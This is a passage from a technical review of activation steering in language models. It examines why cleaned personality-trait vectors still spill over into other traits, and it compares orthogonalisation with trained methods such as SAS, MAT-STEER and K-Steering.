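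If u and w are the same direction, projection sets the first part to zero, but it doesn't remove the second part, which the later layers compute from the cleaned vector.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, Openness is at (1, 0) and Extraversion is at (0.6, 0.8). Suppose both traits keep the same directions at the later layer, but the layers in between add half of the first coordinate to the second. An input of (1, 0) then comes out as (1, 0.5).

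| Steering vector | Dot product with Extraversion when added | Later push on Extraversion | Later push on Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain projection, (0.64, −0.48) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Orthogonal to Jᵀw, (0.39, −0.49) | −0.16 | 0 | 0.39 |

Plain projection cuts the ratio of spillover to intended movement from 1.0 to 0.4. The vector that leaves Extraversion unchanged at the later layer has a negative overlap with Extraversion at the steering layer. It also has lower retention, 0.62 compared with 0.80.

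Everything in this example is linear, so doubling α doubles both the intended effect and the spillover. Residual coupling therefore does not by itself prove that a model entangles traits nonlinearly. Neither do the asymmetric side effects that Ong and colleagues found, because steering trait A can change trait B's readout through J by a different amount, or with a different sign, than steering B changes A's. In the example, the layers turn movement along the first coordinate into movement along the second, but not the reverse.

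Several studies fit this account without testing it directly. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the same first-order expansion to argue that a vector will have more side effects if it lies along many directions to which later features are sensitive, but only to motivate its predictors. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers at layer 16 and measures how far the activations at layers 16 to 31 are from those of a reference dataset. At every layer checked, the distance changed smoothly with α and roughly followed a parabola. This distance measure grows with the square of a small shift, so one would expect a parabola if later activations move in proportion to α. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* concludes that a persona's effect on refusal arises in the later layers.

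Overlap also predicts cross-effects poorly when neither a judge nor generated text can weaken the relationship. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility. He scored each behaviour from the probabilities the model gave to two supplied answers. For each pair of behaviours, he compared the cosine between the two vectors with the change in one behaviour when he steered the other. The relationship was statistically significant but modest.

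The direct test is to average Jᵀw over many prompts, project it out of the steering vector, and compare the result with plain projection at a small α. Backpropagation gives Jᵀw for any prompt in a single backward pass. If later layers cause the residual coupling through the linear term, the new vector should have less spillover. A simpler diagnostic is to steer with an ordinary cleaned vector and record the Extraversion readout at each later layer. A readout that starts at its unsteered value and then drifts would show where the trait returns. No published study seems to have done either test for the Big Five.

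Even a vector cleaned this way could still move other traits, because J depends on the activation and so on the prompt. A vector orthogonal to the average Jᵀw can push Extraversion up on some questions and down on others.

### Different vectors with the same effect

The Jacobian also shows why cosine similarity is an unreliable guide to behaviour. Adding a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to a steering vector doesn't change its linear effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) base the main argument of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* on this fact. They conclude that behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering vector, because infinitely many vectors produce the same outputs.

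Suppose later layers ignore the third coordinate of an activation, and the Openness and Extraversion vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, −0.6). Their dot product is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so a cosine matrix would show the traits as independent. But they affect the model exactly as (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) would, and those vectors have a cosine of 0.6. Projection would change nothing, and all the spillover would remain. With different third coordinates, two vectors with independent effects could appear to overlap, and projection would then remove something harmless.

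The proof has a gap when applied to real models. A vector is invisible on every prompt only if J(x)v₀ = 0 for every prompt x, and the Jacobian differs between prompts, so the set of vectors that meet this condition may be very small. Even for a single prompt, the equation may have no nonzero solution, because the Jacobian of the output scores has more rows (about 50,000, one for each vocabulary entry) than columns (about 4,000). Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that its effective rank is much lower in practice, but they don't measure it.

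Their experiment adds less than its headline result suggests. They built vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, added a random orthogonal component to each, and generated ten answers to each of 100 prompts. The original and altered vectors gave nearly the same average scores, differing by 0.080 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.100 in Llama. (The design closely resembles the one in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, which may be a version of the same work, so the two results are probably not independent.)

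The theory requires a random orthogonal vector to have no effect, but steering with one alone gave 96 to 101 per cent of the trait vector's score. More likely, the scores barely responded to any steering. They came from counts of marker words and features such as sentence length. The reported differences for formality also suggest average scores of about 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, which leaves little room for an increase. The random component was also chosen to keep the altered vector about as long as the original, so it was small unless the vector was rescaled afterwards. If the length changed by less than 5 per cent, the original and altered vectors had a cosine of at least 0.95.

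The mathematical point holds despite these problems. Cosine similarity weights every direction in activation space equally, while the model's later layers amplify some directions and barely respond to others. Cosine similarity can therefore help choose which pairs of traits to test, but a cosine of zero doesn't show that two traits are independent. A better measure would compare Jv with Ju, the two vectors' effects on a later layer, averaged over prompts.

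### Nonlinear effects

True nonlinearity comes from the second-order and higher terms of the expansion. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the terms a linear approximation neglects grow with the square of the steering size. Halving α should therefore halve linear spillover but cut second-order spillover to a quarter. With two vectors, the second-order term also includes an interaction, α₁α₂v₁ᵀHv₂, so their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

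Normalisation is one source of nonlinearity. Before a layer uses an activation, the model rescales it to a standard size. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 10 gives a new length of √125, or about 11.2. Rescaling the result to length 10 then shrinks every original component by about 11 per cent. Extraversion, Agreeableness and everything else in the activation become slightly weaker, even though the added vector is orthogonal to all of them.

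This shrinkage is the same whether one steers up or down, as is every effect that depends on α². These effects cancel when one subtracts the steered-down score from the steered-up score. For example, if a trait's score changes by 0.3α + 0.1α², steering at α = 2 raises it by 1.0, and steering at α = −2 lowers it by 0.2. The difference is 1.2, the same as the linear term alone would give.

All the spillovers that Bhandari and colleagues report are differences of this kind, so second-order effects in the model or in the judge's scoring can't cause the coupling in their tables. The coupling must come from the linear term or from higher odd-order terms, which include saturation at large α. Publishing the steered-up, unsteered and steered-down scores separately would let others calculate the second-order part as the average of the two steered scores minus the unsteered one.

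Tests of additivity also provide evidence against strong interactions. In *PERSONA*, the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors together raised the "careless" score by exactly the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues ran a broader test on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most autoencoder features responded to only one of these concepts, but steering a feature often changed several, "despite a near absence of interaction effects". Steering can therefore have these side effects without any nonlinear interaction between features.

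However, a model could respond nonlinearly to a combined-trait vector even if that vector is a linear combination of single-trait vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* tests whether the vectors themselves combine linearly by measuring how much of a combined-trait vector the single-trait vectors account for, with unrelated trait combinations and random noise as baselines. Testing whether their effects add also requires measuring behaviour under each vector alone and under both together.

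Strong steering makes nonlinearity more likely. Scores that level off as α increases are not enough to show it, because scores with a fixed maximum level off even if the underlying activations keep changing in proportion to α. The clearest test would use several small values of α and measure readouts or log-odds, which have no maximum.

### The model reads its own words

A language model chooses each new token based on the text so far. If steering towards Openness makes an answer begin with an enthusiastic sentence about trying new things, the model has to continue from that sentence. In ordinary text, enthusiastic openings often lead to chatty, friendly text. Extraversion would then rise because of the opening sentence, even if the steering vector had no direct effect on that trait through the model's layers.

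Projection can't prevent this, because the trait enters through the model's input. A small push could also have a disproportionate effect. It may be just enough to replace a neutral first word with a warm one, and the remaining hundred words would follow from that change. Spillover might therefore jump at some value of α even if every layer responded almost linearly.

One way to remove this route is to score fixed answers. The model reads a question with two supplied options, and researchers record how steering changes the probability of each. Raj does this for all seven behaviours in his main tests, but he also found that the effects of steering carried over unevenly to open-ended answers, so the two measures can disagree. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) combines fixed answers with projection. In a preliminary test, it makes the direction for giving in to unsupported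 objections orthogonal to the direction for changing an answer when there is good reason to, then scores multiple-choice answers from TruthfulQA by their likelihood. In such a design, which would also suit personality, any coupling between two cleaned directions must arise inside the model or in the choice of answers.

Tests on fixed answers measure how much coupling remains without feedback, but not how much feedback adds. To measure that, a steered model could write the opening sentence of an answer and an unsteered model could continue it. A judge would rate only the continuation and compare it with the continuation of an unsteered opening. If the continuation of the steered opening sounds more extraverted, the opening's words alone caused the difference. An easier check would be to rate the first and last sentences of steered answers separately, since feedback should make spillover grow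 over the answer. There appear to be no results from either test for cleaned trait vectors.

### One answer, five ratings

Some of the residual coupling may come from the judge rather than the steered model. The Big Five judge's definitions of Extraversion and Neuroticism both refer to mood. Even with separate definitions, a judge may rate a generally appealing answer favourably on every trait, which psychologists call the halo effect. This would produce the pattern in Llama's results, where one mixture of pleasant traits accounts for most of the scores.

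Suppose a judge adds half a point of Extraversion for every point of Openness in the text, whatever the text's real level of Extraversion. The jointly orthonormalised Openness vector has a target contrast of 2.9 in Llama, so this bias alone would produce an Extraversion spillover of 1.45. The measured spillover was 3.0, so a fairly ordinary confusion between traits could account for nearly half of it. No cleaning method could remove that part without also reducing Openness.

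Researchers could measure this confusion without a steered model. They could write answers that vary the traits independently, such as those of a curious person who prefers to be alone and a sociable one who dislikes anything new, and ask the judge to rate all five traits. If the Extraversion ratings rise with Openness in these texts, the judge is responsible, and the slope gives the correction. Human raters should rate the same answers, but they are also prone to halo effects, so their agreement with the judge wouldn't prove that either can separate the traits.

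Overlapping judgements can't explain all the remaining changes, because cleaned vectors still affected refusal when Li and colleagues measured it on separate harmful requests. Confusing sociability with openness would not obviously lead a judge to mistake a refusal to give dangerous instructions for compliance.

### Cultural values

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) reports strong coupling, measured without a judge or generated text. It uses the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (a priority on security) to self-expression.

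They turned survey topics into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law, each with two options. One asks whether the model supports its company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They built difference-of-means vectors from half the dilemmas and tested them on the other half, scoring the model by the probability it gave to option A or B. Their entanglement ratio is the spillover ratio without its sign:

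E = |change on the other axis| / |change on the target axis|

| Model and method | All domains | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, vector only | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, vector only | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3-4B, vector only | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B, vector and country prompt | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, vector and country prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
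| Qwen-3-4B, vector and country prompt | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

With the vector alone, the other axis moved about three quarters as far as the intended one in all three models. Adding a system prompt that described a person from a particular country helped most in Llama, where the overall ratio fell to 0.53, but that figure has a standard deviation of 0.19. The two axes remained strongly coupled on workplace dilemmas in every model.

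The two axes are also correlated across real countries, at 0.474, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models reflect this. The correlation can only be roughly compared with the models' ratios of 0.72 to 0.81, because a correlation is not a ratio of changes. If the axes had equal spread, a country one point higher on one axis would average 0.47 points higher on the other, and by that standard the models' ratios would be too high. Taking absolute values inflates the ratios somewhat, because random movements up and down no longer cancel. The human correlation also describes differences between countries, which can be quite different from differences between individuals.

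Dang and colleagues report that the coupling persists when they use prompts instead of vectors, so it doesn't depend on adding a flawed vector to the activations. But their prompts have the model act like someone from Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam, and countries differ on both axes. A model that followed such a prompt perfectly would often have to move on both. A prompt for more secular values and no change in self-expression would be a fairer test.

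The questions may account for part of the coupling. Attitudes to abortion belong to the traditional axis and attitudes to homosexuality to the survival axis, so a model that became less religious would probably move on both. The researchers also didn't make the vectors orthogonal, so ordinary linear overlap is another possible explanation. The results show that coupling can occur without judges or generated text, but they can't show how much would remain once the overlap is removed.

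The researchers found some evidence that a vector's effect depends on the prompt. When they steered Gemma on the self-expression axis, it also moved a long way on the traditional axis, especially in legal dilemmas. Qwen moved in opposite directions in workplace and legal dilemmas, and the two shifts partly cancelled in the average. A single fixed correction could therefore make the average spillover zero while leaving substantial changes in each domain.

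### Fine-tuned trait adapters

Coupling also appears when researchers train a trait into a model's weights. *Persona Cartography* (2026) uses low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that researchers can add to a model, scale and combine. It trained separate adapters to strengthen and weaken each Big Five trait and tested them in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

The training was designed to keep the traits separate. Each character description specified a high or low level of one trait and no variation in the others. A second language model wrote both the preferred and rejected answers for each training example, which reduced the correlations between traits compared with taking the rejected answer from the model being trained. In Llama-3.1-8B, all ten adapters changed their own trait more than any other, but the traits were still not fully independent.

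That is better selectivity than the Big Five steering vectors achieved in Llama-3-8B. The two experiments used different models, judges and questions, so the difference may not come from training. *Persona Cartography* also calibrated its judge against a panel of judges that people had validated, which may have reduced the confusion between traits.

The adapters' effects were approximately additive, which again suggests that spillover doesn't depend mainly on interactions. When the researchers combined an adapter that lowered Conscientiousness with one that raised Extraversion, each of those two traits ended up close to where its own adapter had put it. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict, so interactions may matter more for traits that neither adapter targets.

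The training procedure itself is evidently another source of side effects. The researchers trained a control adapter in the same way as the trait adapters but told the model not to vary on any of the five traits, and it still changed the model's behaviour. In one test, where a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, it changed the rate of needless apologies almost as much as the adapter for high Agreeableness did. Steering vectors need a similar control, built from two sets of text that have gone through the same process but don't differ in any trait.

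Residual coupling also occurs with the adapters, so it isn't specific to activation steering. This doesn't establish that the coupling is built into the model, because it could also come from the teacher that wrote the training examples, which may associate the traits with each other, or from the judge's ratings of the generated text. Coupling under steering vectors has the same possible causes, plus the addition of a fixed vector at one layer.

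### Which explanations the evidence favours

No experiment so far excludes all the alternatives at once:

| Experiment | Was the overlap removed? | Could generated text contribute? | Could overlapping judgements contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five vectors, Bhandari and colleagues | Only between the new vectors | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal, Li and colleagues | Yes, along one direction | Yes | Unlikely |
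| Seven behaviours, Raj | No | No | No judge |
| Cultural values, Dang and colleagues | No | No | No judge, but related questions |
| Trait adapters, *Persona Cartography* | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |

Incomplete removal is the best-supported explanation for the Big Five, because the cleaned vectors kept part of the other traits' original directions. Better cleaning would fix this. For refusal, the researchers removed the whole estimated direction, and random error is too small to explain what remained. The strongest remaining candidates are additional refusal directions and the linear effect of later layers. If removing a larger space hardly helps but projecting out Jᵀw does, that would favour the later layers.

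Second-order nonlinearity looks unlikely to be the main cause of the published Big Five spillovers, because the way researchers calculate them cancels it. The approximate additivity of vectors, features and adapters also suggests this. However, the additivity tests covered only some combinations and strengths, and saturation could still matter when α is large.

The judge probably contributes to the Big Five results, but its share could be anywhere from small to about half or more. A few dozen carefully written answers would narrow that range considerably. Feedback through generated text is also plausible, but it is almost entirely unmeasured. The results from fixed answers show that coupling can occur without this feedback, though it may explain why a small leftover push on Extraversion becomes a clearly sociable reply.

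## Do vectors trained to avoid interference do better?

Researchers can train steering vectors to interfere less with each other instead of orthogonalising them afterwards. In the one direct comparison on personality, vectors trained this way kept the text coherent at a steering strength where orthogonalised vectors did not. They also changed untargeted traits very little, but nobody has run the same test on orthogonalised vectors.

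Projection starts from finished vectors and changes only the angles between them. It doesn't account for how the model behaves when two of them are added together. Training can do so, either by optimising each vector with the effects of the others included or by penalising overlap alongside another goal. Many directions separate high-trait from low-trait text, and training can find one that also causes little interference.

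### Sequential adaptive steering

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, which appeared at ICML 2026, trains a linear classifier for each Big Five trait and steers with the classifier's weights. Its vectors are therefore readout directions, not differences of means. Each one acts at its own layer, where high-trait and low-trait texts separate best. The training method, sequential adaptive steering (SAS), has three steps:

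1. Train the first trait's classifier on ordinary activations.
2. Run the second trait's texts through the model while adding the first vector at random strengths. Train the second classifier on these shifted activations together with unshifted ones.
3. Continue in the same way for each further trait, adding all the earlier vectors at random strengths.

The random shifts have nothing to do with the second trait's labels, so the classifier treats them as noise and puts less weight on their direction. The formula for the best classifier weights, w = Σ⁻¹δ, shows roughly how this works. Shifts with variance s² along a direction u change Σ to Σ + s²uuᵀ but leave δ, the difference of means, unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, let Openness come first, at (1, 0), and let Extraversion have δ = (0.6, 0.8). If the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the Extraversion weights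 become

w = (0.6/(1 + s²), 0.8)

Without shifts, the cosine with Openness is 0.60. It falls to 0.35 at s² = 1 and 0.15 at s² = 4, and approaches zero as the shifts grow. In this simple case, SAS is a gradual form of sequential orthogonalisation, and the range of training strengths determines how much overlap it removes.

In a real model, the first vector's shift passes through several layers before it reaches the second classifier. SAS therefore reduces overlap with the shift as it appears at that later layer, where it may point in a different direction from the first vector itself. The same training would barely change difference-of-means vectors, because the shifts move the high-trait and low-trait averages by about the same amount.

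The main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and aimed to raise Extraversion and Neuroticism while lowering Agreeableness. The model wrote a short reply to each of the 44 statements in the Big Five Inventory, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5:

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| SAS | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
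| Classifiers trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| SAS at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

SAS moved all three traits much further than separately trained classifiers did, and damaged the text less. The choice of layer mattered just as much, since SAS had almost no effect at random layers. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the table implies shifts of +0.70 for Extraversion and +1.22 for Neuroticism, while the paper elsewhere gives +1.00 and +2.26.

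The researchers also compared SAS with Gram–Schmidt. At α = 1, perplexity was 17.15 with Gram–Schmidt and 17.10 with the separately trained vectors. At α = 1.5, perplexity exceeded 83 for both but was 18.65 for SAS. They conclude that orthogonalising vectors after training is not enough to prevent interference.

That conclusion is reasonable for coherence. But they report no trait scores for Gram–Schmidt, so the comparison doesn't measure spillover, and the methods may have moved the target traits by different amounts. Gram–Schmidt was also at a disadvantage because the vectors act at different layers. Making two of them orthogonal achieves little if the first vector's effect has changed direction by the time it reaches the second vector's layer. A stronger baseline would be to measure that effect at the second layer and project it out there, which requires no training.

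### Spillover with SAS

An appendix reports all five traits for two other personality profiles. The researchers reused the same vectors and changed only their strengths and signs. Targeted traits are in bold:

| Trait | No steering | "Pessimistic" profile | "Sociable" profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.40 | **3.50** | **3.20** |
| Conscientiousness | 4.33 | **3.56** | **3.30** |
| Extraversion | 3.50 | 3.50 | **4.15** |
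| Agreeableness | 4.11 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Neuroticism | 2.62 | **3.25** | 2.72 |

Targeted traits moved by an average of 0.86 points and untargeted ones by 0.07, or 8 per cent as much. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment on the same model, the figure was about 69 per cent after joint orthonormalisation. The difference is unlikely to be due to effects cancelling out. With Bhandari and colleagues' vectors, raising Neuroticism, lowering Conscientiousness and lowering Openness each reduced Agreeableness substantially. The pessimistic profile combines all three changes, yet Agreeableness fell by only 0.11.

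The scoring may explain much of it. The SAS judge rates each reply only on the statement it answers. This avoids the halo effect that may have inflated spillover in the other experiment, but it can miss real spillover. In one example, the steered model responded to a statement about having few artistic interests by calling itself "a total diva" who always has to be the star. The reply sounds extraverted, but the judge would count it only towards Openness.

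The appendix has no results for separately trained or orthogonalised vectors, so it can't show that SAS caused the low spillover. The unsteered Neuroticism score also differs by 0.26 between the two tables, which makes changes of about 0.1 hard to distinguish from noise.

All three profiles steer three traits at once, and the paper reports no spillover figures for steering one trait alone. Training order would matter in that case, as order does with Gram–Schmidt. To steer Openness without moving Extraversion, for example, someone would need to train the Extraversion vector first.

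### MAT-STEER

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, put overlap directly into the training objective. Their method, MAT-STEER, learns all the steering vectors together. It also learns a gate for each vector, which sets how strongly the vector acts on each token:

h' = h + Σₜ Gₜ(h)θₜ

Gₜ(h) = σ(wₜ·h + bₜ)

Here θₜ is the vector for attribute t, and σ is a function that keeps the gate between 0 and 1. The method then rescales h' to the length of the original activation. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

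- **Alignment** measures how far the steered activations of undesirable answers are from the activations of desirable ones. It compares the whole distributions, not only their means.
- **Preservation** penalises open gates on activations that are already desirable.
- **Sparsity** penalises open gates on undesirable activations, so that only the most relevant vectors act on each token.
- **Orthogonality** adds up the squared cosines between the vectors, counting each pair twice.

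The orthogonality penalty discourages overlap between vectors but, unlike projection, does not force it to zero. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 add 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 to the penalty, and training will leave some overlap if removing it would raise the other terms by more than it lowers the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The best weights for question answering were 0.1 for orthogonality, the smallest nonzero value tried, and 0.9 for each gate penalty. Because the terms have different scales, we can't tell from the weights alone which matters more.

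The MAT-STEER experiments cover truthfulness, toxicity, bias and qualities such as helpfulness, but not personality. In Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-STEER raised accuracy from 49.9 to 61.9 per cent on TruthfulQA, from 48.1 to 57.6 per cent on a toxicity test and from 51.8 to 60.3 per cent on a bias test. On each test, it scored 2.2 to 3.3 points higher than the next-best steering method. The aim was to improve every attribute at once, so there was no untargeted attribute to check for spillover.

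Nguyen and colleagues did not test the full method with only the orthogonality penalty removed. Most of their ablation adds one penalty at a time to the alignment term:

| Version | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 49.91% |
| Alignment only | 53.82% |
| Alignment and orthogonality | 54.37% |
| Alignment and preservation | 55.48% |
| Alignment and sparsity | 56.73% |
| All four terms, no rescaling | 59.88% |
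| Full method | 61.94% |

Orthogonality added 0.55 points, compared with 1.66 for preservation and 2.91 for sparsity. The test half of TruthfulQA has about 400 questions, so 0.55 points is about two of them. Orthogonality might contribute more once the gates work well. But the version with both gate penalties probably scores at least as well as the one with sparsity alone, and if so, adding orthogonality to it gains at most 3.2 points.

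The ablation also measures only truthfulness. If overlapping vectors interfere, the harm might appear in toxicity or bias instead, so the small gain on TruthfulQA doesn't show that orthogonality is unimportant.

The gates seem to matter more, but one of the tests supporting them is unreliable. It is supposed to compare gating with steering every token equally in Llama-3.1-8B. The scores with gates in its table are Llama's, but the unsteered scores are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B.

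### Nonlinear steering

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replace fixed vectors with a small neural network that classifies activations by attribute. Their method, K-Steering, calculates how to change an activation so that the network's scores rise for the wanted attributes and fall for any unwanted ones:

h' = h − α∇L(h)

The loss L is the average score of the unwanted attributes minus the average score of the wanted ones. Its gradient depends on h, so the steering direction can change with the prompt, unlike with a fixed vector.

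They tested six conversational tones and ten debating styles in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They mainly compared K-Steering with averaging the attributes' difference-of-means vectors. A second classifier measured how much each method raised the probability of the requested attributes. For tones in OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised it by 0.37 and averaged vectors raised it by 0.11 when they requested one tone. The increases were 0.21 and 0.13 for two tones, and 0.09 and 0.04 for three.

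In four of the five combinations of model and dataset, K-Steering's lead was smaller with three attributes than with one. If its main advantage were less interference, its lead should hold up best when several attributes are combined. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, because both methods had less effect as the number of attributes grew.

The measurement may also favour K-Steering, since the second classifier has the same design as the one that does the steering. Oozeer and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the 15 cases where the two methods differed most. The judge preferred K-Steering in eight of the ten cases with one or two attributes, but only two of the five with three. When the researchers steered every layer at once, neither method was clearly better.

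None of these scores measures spillover into untargeted attributes. The classifier's probabilities would measure it poorly because they must add up to 1, so raising one tone's probability lowers the total for the others. K-Steering can push away from an unwanted attribute, but keeping an untargeted trait at its usual level would require a different loss, such as a penalty on any change in that trait's score.

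### What the methods cost

All the trained methods need labelled examples for every trait they are meant to keep separate, and so does projection. They differ more in how much work it takes to add another trait:

| | Projection | SAS | MAT-STEER | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | High and low examples of each trait | About 10,000 examples per trait | Desirable and undesirable examples of each attribute | Answers labelled by attribute |
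| Training after collecting activations | None | One linear classifier per trait, in sequence | All vectors and gates together | One neural network |
| Does the order of traits matter? | Only for sequential methods | Yes | No | No |
| To protect another trait | Recalculate the projection | Retrain the later classifiers | Retrain the whole set | Retrain the network |

MAT-STEER may need less data than SAS. For helpfulness and related qualities, Nguyen and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples per attribute and trained on 40 per cent of them. Once trained, SAS slows generation very little. Steering up to five traits added less than 5 milliseconds to the time needed to generate 50 tokens. K-Steering must calculate a gradient whenever it steers, and the computation it needs rises in proportion to the number of steps it takes.

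None of these methods protects a trait that nobody thought to include. The developer would have to notice the side effect and collect examples of it before any of the methods could correct it.

### Does any result isolate orthogonality?

No published comparison measures spillover while changing only the overlap between vectors. SAS changes the overlap, but it also trains each classifier on the activations it will receive during steering. SAS beat Gram–Schmidt on coherence, which suggests that training on these activations matters, although the mismatch between layers could also explain the result.

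*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* seems to come closest, because it keeps the original vectors and does no further training. The goal was to make Llama-2-7B-chat less sycophantic and warmer at the same time. Adding the two vectors in the usual way lowered the warmth score from 61.5 to 30.0. The orthogonal version lowered it only to 42.0, and the sycophancy score was 51.5 in both cases.

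Their method describes each activation in coordinates that use the steering vectors as axes, changes the coordinates for the target traits, and converts the result back. According to the published formulas, this adds exactly the same vectors as ordinary steering. In the two-dimensional example, raising the Openness coordinate by 5 leaves the Extraversion coordinate unchanged, but converting back moves the activation by (5, 0), which still shifts it 3 units along the Extraversion vector.

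The change of axes therefore can't explain the higher warmth score by itself. Different steering strengths might explain it, since the researchers also adjust the range of α for each vector. Another version of their method sets each coordinate to a chosen value instead of adding to it. In that version the new axes do change how far each activation moves, but warmth was only one point higher, at 43.0.
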